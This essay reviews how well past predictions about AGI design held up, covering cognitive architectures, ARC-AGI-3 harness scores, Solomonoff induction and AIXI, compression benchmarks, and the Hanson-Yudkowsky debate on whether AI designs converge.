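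Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, predicted that one form of logic could handle learning, planning and perception together. He defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with too little knowledge and too few resources, and designed the logic for this situation. His Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) appears in most lists of cognitive architectures, but he didn't want to assemble it from different methods.

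In NARS the truth of a statement depends on the evidence the system has seen. If *w* is the number of relevant cases and *w*⁺ the number that fit, the statement's frequency is *w*⁺/*w* and its confidence is *w*/(*w* + 1). If the system has seen ten ravens and nine were black, "ravens are black" has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of about 0.91. After a thousand ravens the confidence is 0.999, but it never reaches 1, so new evidence can always change the system's assessment. Researchers working with Cisco, the network equipment company, have used a version of NARS to interpret scenes from street cameras. A neural network recognised the cars and pedestrians, and NARS reasoned about what they were doing. Wang was right that a single mechanism could cover a wide range of tasks, though the mechanism that succeeded was not a logic.

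Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer, also expected one mechanism. In *On Intelligence* (2004) he argued that every region of the cortex runs the same algorithm, which remembers sequences of patterns and predicts what comes next. He founded Numenta to reproduce it. In the 2021 version of his theory, about 150,000 cortical columns each learn their own models of objects and vote on what the person is looking at or touching. Hawkins predicted that deep learning would not produce general intelligence unless it adopted principles like these.

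Numenta's early programs found some use in detecting anomalies in server data. By 2023 the company was selling software that runs transformers efficiently on ordinary processors, and a separate research project was developing the theory of columns with a program that recognises household objects by moving a sensor over them. Hawkins's idea of repeating one learning unit many times and training it to predict was a good guess, since a transformer also stacks copies of the same kind of block. His forecast that builders would have to follow the cortex closely has fared badly so far.

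### What AGI researchers and other experts expected

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a March 2009 conference for AGI researchers. The survey asked which kind of software the first AGIs would be based on and offered eight answers. Seven named a single approach, such as neural networks, evolutionary learning, probability theory or a hand-written store of knowledge like Cyc. The eighth was an integrative design that combined several approaches.

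AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that a strong majority of respondents thought integrative designs were more likely to contribute critically to AGI than narrow technical approaches. None of the seven specific approaches, which included neural networks, had strong support from more than a few people, though probability theory had the most.

This is evidence of what AGI builders thought, but only weak evidence of what experts in general thought. The sample was tiny, and its members had chosen to attend a conference in a series that Goertzel, the leading advocate of integrative designs, had helped start. The answer was also easy to give, because a design that combines every method includes whichever one turns out to be right.

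Most respondents thought that $100 billion a year in funding would bring AGI only a few years closer, and several thought it would slow progress by attracting people who cared more about funding than research. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) adds that they were especially doubtful about concentrating the money on a few approaches. AI companies later spent enormous sums on one approach and built the most capable systems so far. The survey also makes it harder for Goertzel to blame OpenCog's failure on funding, since the people at his own conference had not considered funding the main obstacle.

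A larger survey followed just as deep learning was taking off. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent questions to 549 people between November 2012 and May 2013, and 170 replied. They were 43 participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 72 from two AGI conferences, 26 members of the Greek AI association, and 29 of the 100 most-cited AI authors.

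Müller and Bostrom defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They asked respondents to name the "research approaches that might contribute the most to the development of such HLMI" by choosing any number of 17 answers.

| Answer | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Architectures that integrate several cognitive modules | 42.0% |
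| Algorithms that neuroscientists find in the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Some method that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

Only about four more people chose integrated architectures than neural networks, a difference too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size. The groups gave similar answers on most approaches. The exception was whole brain emulation, which was chosen by 46% of the AGI conference group and none of the most-cited authors.

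These experts did better than the 21 at AGI-09, because networks, hardware and data, the three ingredients of deep learning, were each chosen by over a third of them. Those who ticked all three would deserve the credit, but the published totals don't show how many did. The wording of the options was also a problem. One anonymous respondent, in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, wanted a box for machine learning instead of one for neural networks. Müller and Bostrom wrote that the particular options didn't matter much, since they had included the question partly to make people think about what HLMI requires before giving a date.

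### One network for many subjects

The builders of cognitive architectures expected different kinds of thinking to need different algorithms, but the evidence is clearly against this. A single network trained on text, images and other data uses the same parameters to translate, write programs, prove theorems and explain jokes. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it began releasing in September 2026, claims leading results in computer use, web browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. OpenAI hasn't published the model's design, so outsiders can't rule out some separate parts, but open models show that one network can cover most of this range.

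Many large models are divided into "experts", mainly to save computation, since most of the network can stay idle for any given token. Each expert layer of Kimi K2 has 384 of them, and a small routing network picks eight for each token, in addition to one that is always active. All the experts have the same layout, and nobody assigns them subjects. A defender of modules might reply that trained networks develop modules of their own, but researchers at the French company Mistral found no obvious division by topic when they examined which experts their Mixtral model used.

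Minsky's complaint about short-term memory has held up better. Transformers can attend to earlier text, which gives them a working memory that the networks of 1990 lacked. So a uniform network did need an extra piece of architecture before it could reason or parse well, but it needed far less variety than Minsky thought, because the same mechanism works for every subject.

Hanson expected capable AIs to contain many different modules, so the success of single networks across many domains counts against him. It is less clear that it counts for Yudkowsky. He has since said that he argued against Hanson on this point, and that events proved him right about one system covering many domains. A search of the debate book for the 2023 claim-by-claim count did not turn up the passage he described. He may have made the argument somewhere else, and his 2017 essay on AlphaGo Zero comes close to it, but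 by then deep learning had been succeeding for five years. His general view that a few insights would be enough fits a single network better than Hanson's view does, so he gets some credit under the surprise criterion, but less than he would for an explicit prediction.

### The code around the network

AI systems in 2026 usually combine a neural network with code, called a harness, that controls what information the network receives, runs the tools it calls and stores notes. The design can look a lot like Soar's, with a working memory, a long-term memory and a loop that chooses one action after another. If much of a system's ability comes from the harness, the old plan of assembling specialised modules may have been better than it seems.

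ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives an unusually clean measurement of how much the harness matters. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal and the rules. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for each level compares the number of actions the AI takes with the number taken by the second-best of ten first-time human players. The score is the square of the human-to-AI ratio, with a maximum of 1, so an AI that takes twenty actions where the person took ten scores 0.25.

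In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and compacted long conversations so the model could reuse earlier work. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had shown a similar gap in scores in July.

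| Model | What carries over between actions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official harness, which discards the model's reasoning | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own harness, with reasoning and summaries | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness, with notes the model selects | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter, with reasoning and compacted history | 99.9% |

So the same network gained 37 points from better handling of its memory. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when the testers set its reasoning effort to none, 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. On the tests Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter cut token use by 49% and made the runs about 3.7 times as fast.

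This is evidence that a network alone is not a complete mind. Someone who predicted in 2008 that an AGI would need a separate system for managing memory could reasonably claim to have been partly right. But OpenCog's designers went much further and predicted separate algorithms for logic, skills, attention and perception, whereas here a single network works out the rules of the game, makes the plans and decides on the moves. The adapter adds no knowledge of games or method of reasoning.

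Harnesses that do contain such knowledge generalise poorly, as critics of hand-built AI would expect. The foundation and researchers at Duke University gave an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, a harness made by hand for one of the games. The model scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, objects to harnesses custom-made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every user, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

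A better network also raised the score by 55 points without any change of harness, from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with Astra, both in the Standard harness. This gain is only roughly comparable with the 37 points from the adapter, because 99.9% is at the ceiling of the test and the adapter might have added more on a harder one.

ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing their mechanics as logical rules in a shorthand it had made up. Minsky had said that a mind needs both symbols and something fuzzier, and Astra seems to use both. But he expected people to build the connection between them, whereas Astra's network produced the symbols itself after training.

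Some of what harnesses do may also move into the networks. Users first got models to reason step by step by asking them to in their prompts, and developers later trained models to do it without being asked. The ARC Prize Foundation expects the best ideas from harnesses to be built into models in the same way. Memory may be harder to build in, since models still learn very little from use. Legg expected a change of architecture to solve this, but for now developers mostly rely on notes, summaries and stored reasoning. If that is still true when someone builds an undisputed AGI, the advocates of cognitive architectures will have been right about at least the memory module.

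## Prediction and compression as the basis of general intelligence

The builders of cognitive architectures tried to list the parts of a mind. Another group, mostly mathematicians and specialists in data compression, left the machine's architecture open and tried to say what any mind has to do. They thought it mainly has to predict, and that a good enough general method of prediction would be most of an AGI. Some of them added that predicting well and compressing well are the same ability, so the size of compressed files could measure progress in AI.

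### Solomonoff induction

The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor in the 1960s. Suppose someone has seen the digits 0101010101 and wants to predict the next one. Solomonoff's method considers every computer program whose output starts with those digits and counts the next digit each one prints as a vote. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. A program that keeps printing 01 is very short. One that prints 01 five times and then switches to ones needs extra instructions, and if these take 20 bits, it gets about a millionth of the shorter program's weight. The method therefore predicts 0 with near certainty.

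Legg (2008) calls Solomonoff induction a kind of grand unified theory of inductive inference in *Machine Super Intelligence*, the doctoral thesis he wrote before co-founding DeepMind. The method learns fast because its total error has a fixed limit. If a 1,000-bit program can describe the process behind the data, the squared errors in the predicted probabilities add up to less than about 700 on average, however long the sequence runs.

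### AIXI

Solomonoff's predictor only watches. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, added actions and rewards by combining it with decision theory, and the German computer scientist's ideal agent became known as AIXI. At each step, AIXI chooses this action:

*a*ₜ = arg max{*a*ₜ} Σ{*o*ₜ, *r*ₜ} … max{*a*ₜ₊ₘ} Σ{*o*ₜ₊ₘ, *r*ₜ₊ₘ} (*r*ₜ + … + *r*ₜ₊ₘ) × Σ{*q*} 2^−ℓ(*q*)

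Here *t* is the present step and *m* is how many further steps the agent looks ahead. The letters *a*, *o* and *r* stand for its actions, observations and rewards, and the curly brackets show what each maximum or sum runs over. *q* is a program that might describe the world, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. The last sum includes only programs that, when run on an idealised computer *U* with the agent's actions as input, output all the observations and rewards so far, followed by the imagined future ones.

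The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum gives each possible future a weight, as in Solomonoff induction. AIXI multiplies this weight by the total reward in that future. It then works back from the last step to the present, summing over everything the world might do and picking the best action whenever it would have a choice. "Arg max" means the action that gives the highest result.

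Nobody can run AIXI, because it would have to find every program that fits its observations, and some programs run forever without printing anything more. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of these in advance. Even the length of the shortest program that prints a given text is impossible to compute in general, and Matt Mahoney gives a short proof in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*. If a program could compute this length, someone could write another small program that goes through all texts in order and prints the first one whose shortest program has at least 10,000 bits. But that small program would itself be much shorter than 10,000 bits, which is a contradiction.

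Hutter also designed a version that considers only programs of up to *l* bits and runs each for at most *t* steps. It needs about *t* × 2ˡ steps for every decision. If programs were limited to 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, a computer doing 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about 40,000 years per decision, even if each program ran for a single step.

AIXI was meant as a standard to aim at, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) claimed to give strong arguments that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Legg cited a proof that no agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that this is weak support for AIXI, because the same is true of every agent when all computable environments are included. They also showed that AIXI's behavior depends heavily on the choice of *U*. With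 a bad choice, AIXI can initially assign such a high probability to disaster after any unusual action that it never tries one.

### Why good prediction is good compression

A compressor saves space by giving likely symbols short codes. In the best possible code, a symbol with probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits, the same measure of surprise that Hanson used for forecasts. A symbol with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/4 takes 2 bits.

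Suppose a file contains only the letters A, B and C, and a model gives A a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. The codes 0 for A, 10 for B and 11 for C fit these probabilities exactly. ABAC becomes 010011, which is six bits long, while a code with two bits per letter would need eight. The six bits equal log₂ 64, because the model gave the whole text a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/4, or 1/64.

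If a better model uses a pattern to give the next letter a probability of 0.99, encoding that letter takes only about 0.014 bits. Arithmetic coding makes such fractions of a bit usable by encoding the whole file as one long number. The decompressor recovers the text by running the same model to get the same predictions. The size of the compressed file is therefore the sum of the bits needed for each letter, so any improvement in prediction makes the file smaller.

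### Mahoney's argument and the Hutter Prize

In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999), Mahoney argued that nobody could compress text really well without solving AI. A good compressor has to assign a higher probability to "recognize speech" than to "reckon eyes peach", although the two sound almost the same. A program that matched the probability people give to every possible text could answer any question by comparing the probabilities of the question followed by each possible answer. Its answers would be statistically the same as a person's, so it would pass the Turing test. Mahoney concluded that optimal compression is harder than passing the test.

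Mahoney argued that people are good at the difficult part of compression, which is judging how likely a sentence is. He was answering the objection that people are intelligent but bad at compressing files. He said they fail at the easy part, reproducing exactly the same probabilities when the file is decompressed, because their estimates vary even from one day to the next.

The argument works for a perfect model but is weaker for imperfect ones. Most of the unpredictability in ordinary text comes from names, word choice and changes of subject. Predicting the last step of a proof correctly may shorten the compressed version of a whole book by only a few bits, so a model could compress text nearly as well as a person and still be much worse at mathematics.

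In August 2006 Hutter turned the idea into a contest. KurzweilAI's *Hutter Prize for Lossless Compression of Human Knowledge* (2006) announced €50,000 for compressing the first 100 megabytes of Wikipedia to less than the record of 18 megabytes. In 2020 Hutter raised the fund to €500,000 and the file size to one gigabyte. Beating the record by 3% wins 3% of the fund, and the minimum improvement is 1%.

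The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* page illustrates the reasoning with a passage on web documents that has twelve words missing. A reader who knows no English could fill in a few by matching patterns. Someone who knows English can work out that one missing word must be "two", because the sentence then lists two things, and an expert can fill in almost all the gaps. One can therefore delete more words without losing information when the reader understands more.

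Entrants have to reproduce the file exactly, and the size of the decompressor counts towards the total. Otherwise someone could hide the whole text in the decompressor and submit an empty archive. The programs may use only one ordinary processor core and ten gigabytes of memory, with no graphics chips. Hutter wanted to reward new ideas rather than expensive hardware, and to let people with cheap computers compete.

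According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* page, the record for the larger file fell from 116.7 million bytes in 2019 to 110.8 million in September 2024, or about 0.89 bits per character. By then the contest had paid out €29,945. The winning programs combine the predictions of many small models and require a lot of careful tuning.

*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* argues that after twenty years the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI, because its rules exclude the scale at which modern AI improves. A model that is a terabyte larger than another and saves a hundredth of a bit per byte of text has to compress 800 terabytes before the savings make up for its extra size. On a one-gigabyte file, it would score far worse than the smaller model.

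The rule about size doesn't exclude every neural network. A short program can describe an untrained network, which can then learn from the file as it compresses it, predicting each piece before training on it. The decompressor repeats the same training, so the entry doesn't need to include the learned parameters. Fabrice Bellard did this with a transformer of 56 million parameters on a single graphics card, and beat the best conventional program by the theorists' own measure. Mahoney's benchmark accepts such entries, but they are too slow to meet the hardware limits of Hutter's contest.

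### A version of AIXI that ran

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues, 2009) introduced the first practical agent built directly from AIXI. It replaced the sum over all programs with a sum over prediction suffix trees. Each tree predicts the next bit from what followed the most recent bits when they appeared earlier in the agent's history. A method called context tree weighting averages over all the trees up to a chosen depth and favours the simpler ones, which preserves some of Solomonoff's preference for short explanations. To plan, the agent simulated possible futures with this model and spent most of the simulations on promising actions. Near-perfect play took between 250 and 25,000 simulations per decision, depending on the task.

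The agent learned to play several small games almost perfectly without being told their rules. It received only strings of bits for its observations and rewards.

| Task | What the agent had to cope with | Turns of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | Different places that look the same | 2,500 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | An opponent who repeats rock after winning with it | 10,000 |
| Tiger behind one of two doors | Sounds that give the right door 85% of the time | 25,000 |
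| Tic-tac-toe | An opponent who moves at random | 500,000 |
| Kuhn poker | Hidden cards and bluffing, with a three-card deck | 5,000,000 |

It also played a version of Pacman in which it could see only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

The number of turns in the table grows quickly, in large part because the tree model keeps separate statistics for each pattern of recent bits, so the agent can't recognise that two long histories are alike in the ways that matter. In Pacman it used 26 bits for each turn and looked back 96 bits, which gave it a memory of less than four turns. Veness and colleagues wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. A grey picture of 84 by 84 pixels has about 56,000 bits, and 96 bits would cover only twelve of the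 pixels. The agent also had to explore by making random moves, because working out when exploration is worthwhile, as AIXI would, took too much computation.

### Legg's thesis and the founding of DeepMind

In his thesis, supervised by Hutter, Legg asked whether attempts to scale AIXI down had been disappointing for some fundamental reason. He showed that any predictor a computer can run fails completely on some sequence. Running the predictor and always writing down the opposite of its guess produces such a sequence, and the program for it is barely longer than the predictor. So a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself. Legg concluded that "elegant and highly general constructive theories of prediction simply do not exist".

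This does not rule out the transformer, whose training program is short, because Legg also proved that a simple predictor can learn some extremely complex sequences, such as any that ends up repeating a pattern, no matter how long and random the pattern is. A simple predictor can also learn any sequence that a computer can generate reasonably quickly, though his proof relies on trying an impractically large number of programs. He thought researchers should look for the kinds of sequence that a program can learn efficiently. Experiments later showed that human text is one of them.

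Legg's thesis on ideal prediction is noncommittal about how to build AGI. He discussed scaling down AIXI, simulating the brain and evolving an intelligent program, and said it was difficult to estimate how likely any of them was to work. He listed neural networks along with Bayesian networks, reasoning engines and about a dozen other techniques that might suddenly advance. He was more definite about how to measure progress. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) had proposed a formal measure that adds up the reward an agent would earn in every computable environment, giving simpler ones more weight. Legg suggested testing agents on trivial problems first and adding harder ones, while checking that they could still do the easy ones.

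After his doctorate, Legg joined a neuroscience unit at University College London. In one talk, he planned to cover AIXI and its Monte Carlo approximation, then ask whether studying the brain could help in building an AI. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer, and Mustafa Suleyman. That summer, Hassabis gave a talk on combining neuroscience with machine learning as a new approach to AGI. The founders planned to draw on the brain for ideas about which algorithms might work, build agents that learn from rewards, and test them on games.

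Part of the theory survived in DeepMind's first famous result. In 2015 the company reported that one program had learned 49 Atari video games from the pixels and the score, and had reached at least three quarters of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. Legg, Veness and David Silver, who had also worked on the AIXI approximation, were co-authors. Using the same agent in many environments fitted Legg's idea of intelligence well. But the agent learned with a convolutional neural network instead of suffix trees, and the network estimated how much reward each action would bring without predicting the next image.

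### How much credit the principle deserves

Language models revived interest in prediction as a basis for general intelligence. In pretraining, developers adjust a network to reduce the average of log(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. A text compressor needs to minimize the same quantity. In 2023 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind, including Hutter and Veness, tested language models as compressors in "Language Modeling Is Compression". The language model Chinchilla compressed the Hutter Prize's one-gigabyte file to 8.3% of its size, against about 11% for the prize record. It also compressed pieces of images and recorded speech better than the standard PNG and FLAC formats, although its developers had trained it mainly on text.

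Those figures leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla's parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, and counting them, as the prize's rules require, would make the compressed result about 140 times the size of the original file. Chinchilla had probably also seen much of the file in training, since its training text included Wikipedia. Its results on images and speech are better evidence that it had learned something general. In 2025 Ziguang Li and colleagues reported that large models could compress images, video and sound to roughly half the size that leading formats achieve, again without counting the models.

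Compression also turned out to be a good measure of ability, as Mahoney and Hutter had claimed. In 2024 Yuzhen Huang and colleagues compared about thirty language models and found a correlation of about −0.95 between the bits a model needed to encode each character of text and its average score on tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. Someone who believed in 2008 that predicting text well enough would require broad understanding should have been less surprised by GPT-3 than almost anyone else in this history.

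Someone who accepted the principle still would not have known what to build. Around 2008, its supporters built suffix trees and mixtures of small models, and Legg named a dozen possible techniques without choosing one. Predicting text was not a distinctive goal either. As Mahoney pointed out, speech researchers already ranked their language models by how well they predicted text, and they had no particular reason to think this would lead to AGI.

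When the theorists gave specific advice, it was often wrong. Mahoney rejected a file larger than a gigabyte partly because he thought more text would produce worse models, which could count phrases without learning grammar or meaning. Qwen3's developers later trained it on more than 100,000 times as much text. Hutter's rules penalised large models and banned the chips that made them possible. Both men reasonably wanted to prevent memorisation, but the models that memorised the most also generalised best.

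The principle was more useful to people who already believed in large networks. In 2017 Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its units came to track whether a review was positive or negative, although the network had not been trained to do this. The result encouraged OpenAI to try prediction on a larger scale, and the first GPT followed a year later. Sutskever has since used compression and Solomonoff's theory to explain why such training works. The principle therefore helped OpenAI decide what to build, but only after results in 2012 had shown which kind of predictor to use.

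Training for current systems also involves more than prediction, because developers follow pretraining with reinforcement learning. This can make a model worse at prediction. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's stated probabilities matched its accuracy closely after pretraining, but much less closely after the later training. In a contest that measured only compression, the model would score lower after that training, even though it had become much more useful.

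AIXI fares better than the Hutter Prize because Hutter always said that an agent needs both a predictor and a way to pursue rewards. The systems of 2026 have both, but they combine them differently. AIXI would keep its predictions separate and search through them for the best action, while reinforcement learning changes the same network that learned to predict, so that it tends to act well without an explicit search. AIXI would also keep revising its model of the world after every observation, whereas language models mostly stop changing their parameters when training ends. Hutter's formula doesn't provide a way to fix that with a reasonable amount of computation.

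## Whether AI designs would stay different or converge and share

By 2026 most leading AI developers used roughly the same method: they trained a transformer to predict text, then trained it further with rewards. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI projects would ever become this similar. The question mattered to their debate about foom because an improvement to one AI is of little use to others with different designs, so its owner keeps the whole benefit and can build on it. If the designs are alike, rivals can copy the improvement and nobody stays far ahead for long.

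### Separate species or a common standard

In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* (2008), Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody writing a new AI program could buy ready-made knowledge and add it to the program. A chess programmer could get a database of old games, but the program still had to learn from them itself.

Yudkowsky thought sharing ideas would be hard even for two AIs running the same source code. If both saw an apple for the first time, each would form its own concept of the apple and build further ideas on it, so their thoughts would effectively be in different languages. They could match up that one concept because they had seen the same apple, and they could slowly build a shared vocabulary by looking at more things together. But they would need a special language to do this, and between two different designs the work would be immense. Cheaper computers would make sharing even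 less attractive, since it would be easier to pass on the raw data and let each AI learn from it separately.

For the same reason, Yudkowsky thought improvements to an AI's code would not spread to other AIs. He argued that an AI can change its own code much more easily than it can sell the change to an AI written differently. He granted that a very general insight might be worth selling, but an AI able to understand and install it would already be able to do AI research, so the takeoff would probably have started by then. He also made an exception for AIs that one maker had designed to trade with each other. In the 2011 live debate, he compared AI projects to species, which share genes among their own members but not with other species.

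Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was describing an immature technology. He argued that almost every new technology starts out in a wide variety of styles, such as steam-powered cars and pneumatic mail, and then settles on what later looks like the obvious design. Designs vary most while people only imagine them. Once people build them, they learn what works, and popular approaches become hard to displace because everyone else uses them. Competitors then make small variations on the standard. Hanson thought AGI builders differed so much because they were visionaries, and that commercial software developers tried much harder to be compatible. He had hoped Cyc might serve as a shared resource, and thought the contents of emulated brains could be another.

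### How far designs have converged

Google researchers designed the transformer for translation, and within a few years it had spread to most of the field. In 2020 another Google team adapted it to images by cutting each picture into 196 small squares and treating each square like a word. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but matched or beat them when trained on hundreds of millions. OpenAI's Whisper (2022) used a transformer trained on 680,000 hours of recordings to transcribe speech. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 used attention to predict the shapes of proteins. Most recent video generators also use transformers.

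Improvements now spread easily between rivals. In 2024 DeepSeek published a way to compress the data a transformer stores about earlier text, so that long conversations need less memory. In 2025 its Chinese competitor Moonshot used this method and most of the layout of DeepSeek's V3 model in Kimi K2. Moonshot made some changes, such as using one and a half times as many experts in each layer and half as many attention heads. These look very much like the small variations on a standard that Hanson expected. Even Yudkowsky later acknowledged that chess programs had gained from shared techniques.

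The transformer still has rivals, mostly because attention requires much more computation as texts get longer. It compares every token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, instead keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it with each token, as the LSTM did. Developers can train Mamba much faster than an LSTM, but its fixed-size memory still loses details.

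Several companies therefore combine the two in hybrid models. IBM's Granite 4.0 models have nine Mamba layers for each attention layer. In Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, three of every four layers are of a similar type that needs less computation, and Alibaba kept this arrangement for Qwen3.5 in 2026. MiniMax, another Chinese company, used a hybrid in its M1 model but returned to full attention for M2 in late 2025, after finding that hybrids did worse on complicated reasoning. These hybrids are in use, but all of them keep some of the transformer. The largest American companies no longer publish their designs, so outsiders can't be sure how similar the latest models are.

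Hanson clearly did better here. He described how the field would settle on one design, though he didn't predict which. Yudkowsky treated the diversity of designs he saw at AGI conferences as a reason to expect improvements to stay local. Conditions then changed drastically, which Yudkowsky had said would make his argument fail.

Convergence went further than Hanson expected in one respect, because developers came to use the same trained model, as well as the same design, for many jobs. In the same 2008 post, Yudkowsky argued against a future of many specialised AIs that could match a person's full range of abilities only as a group. He thought an AI that could do biology research as a human does would need a whole mind, which could also learn other jobs, just as no economy can make toasters and nothing else. This passage comes close to the argument that was not found in the debate book in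 the 2023 count, so Yudkowsky has a better claim to have foreseen general models than the count suggested.

### Reusing and averaging trained networks

Sharing a design is easier than sharing what an AI has learned. The simplest way to share what it has learned is to copy a trained network and continue training it on something else, which developers call fine-tuning. In 2008, Yudkowsky asked whether AI developers could buy learned content off the shelf. They couldn't then, but they can now. The website Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, many free to download.

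A developer can also connect two networks that learned separately. In 2023 Haotian Liu and colleagues built LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures, from an image network and a language model. They first trained only a grid of numbers that converts the image network's output into the form the language model uses for words, using about 600,000 captioned pictures. They then fine-tuned the language model on about 158,000 examples of questions and instructions. Both steps together took less than a day on eight chips. To use Yudkowsky's example, one network had learned its concept of an apple from photographs and the other from text, and connecting them took little work.

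Another method is to average the parameters of two networks. This usually fails if the networks were trained separately, even when they have the same layout and do the same job. Suppose a tiny network has two hidden units. One passes on *x* when *x* is positive, the other passes on −*x* when *x* is negative, and the output adds the two, giving the absolute value of *x*. A second network does the same thing with its units in the opposite order. The weights into the hidden units are 1 and −1 in the first network, and −1 and 1 in the second. Both pairs average to 0, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input.

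Large networks have the same problem with thousands of units per layer, because training doesn't assign particular jobs to particular units. But if both networks start as copies of one pretrained model, units in the same position usually keep similar jobs. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned one image network many times with different settings and averaged the weights. The averaged network was often more accurate than the best single version. The Canadian company Cohere reported in 2025 that it had fine-tuned separate copies of a model for areas such as code, mathematics and safety, then merged them.

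Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues showed in 2022 that software can sometimes reorder one network's units to match another's before averaging the two. This worked well for some very wide, separately trained image networks, but much less well on harder problems. So far, averaging has been useful mainly within a family of models. Such families resemble the species in Yudkowsky's comparison, except that anyone can download an open model and use it to make a new member of its family.

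### Translating between separately trained models

An embedding model turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to translate one model's lists into another's without any examples of the same text encoded by both models. This is harder than the task of Yudkowsky's two AIs, because those AIs could both look at the same apple.

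For each pair of models, the researchers trained a translator on one model's embeddings of a million short passages and the other model's embeddings of a million different passages. The translator maps both kinds of embedding into a shared space and back out. Other networks are trained to distinguish its translations from genuine embeddings, which forces it to produce realistic ones. A realistic translation could still be wrong. For example, the translator could turn embeddings of text about apples into realistic embeddings of text about oranges. The training therefore also penalises the translator if an embedding changes when it is translated to the other model's space and back, or if texts that were close together end up far apart. When the researchers left out any of these parts, the translator failed.

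To test the translations, Jha and colleagues compared each one with the real embeddings of 8,192 texts and checked whether the right one was closest. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, from 1 for identical directions to about 0 for unrelated ones. For medical records, they used the same translators without further training.

| From | To | Similarity before | Similarity after | Right text closest |
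|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR | GTE | 0.04 | 0.87 | 93% |
| Granite | Stella | 0.01 | 0.79 | 98% |
| E5 | GTR | 0.03 | 0.74 | 82% |
| Stella | CLIP, trained partly on images | – | 0.77 | 31% |
| GTE | CLIP | – | 0.62 | 0% |
| GTR, medical records | GTE | – | 0.84 | 12% |

The low similarities before translation support half of the apple argument, because the two models' raw numbers have nothing obvious in common. But the models arrange meanings in such similar patterns that a program can match them up without any shared examples. The program needs plenty of data. It found the right text 1% of the time with only 10,000 embeddings from one of the two models, and 81% of the time with 50,000.

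The experiment doesn't show that translation would work between two radically different designs, because the models all descend from transformers and were trained on similar kinds of text. The similarity score also overstates the medical result, since medical records resemble each other and a translation can be close to the right record but closer to several wrong ones. An embedding holds only the gist of a passage, so translating it doesn't give one model another's ability to write programs or prove theorems.

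### Training one model on another's outputs

Language models mostly pass on skills by distillation, in which a student model trains on what a teacher model produces. In 2023 researchers at Stanford fine-tuned a small open model on 52,000 instructions and answers that an OpenAI model had written. This cost less than $600 and made the small model much better at following instructions. In 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned several of Alibaba's and Meta's open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them solutions written with its R1 model. One student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the American mathematics competition that DeepSeek had used to test R1-Zero, even though its design differed from R1's. The same base model scored 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it by reinforcement learning, without a teacher.

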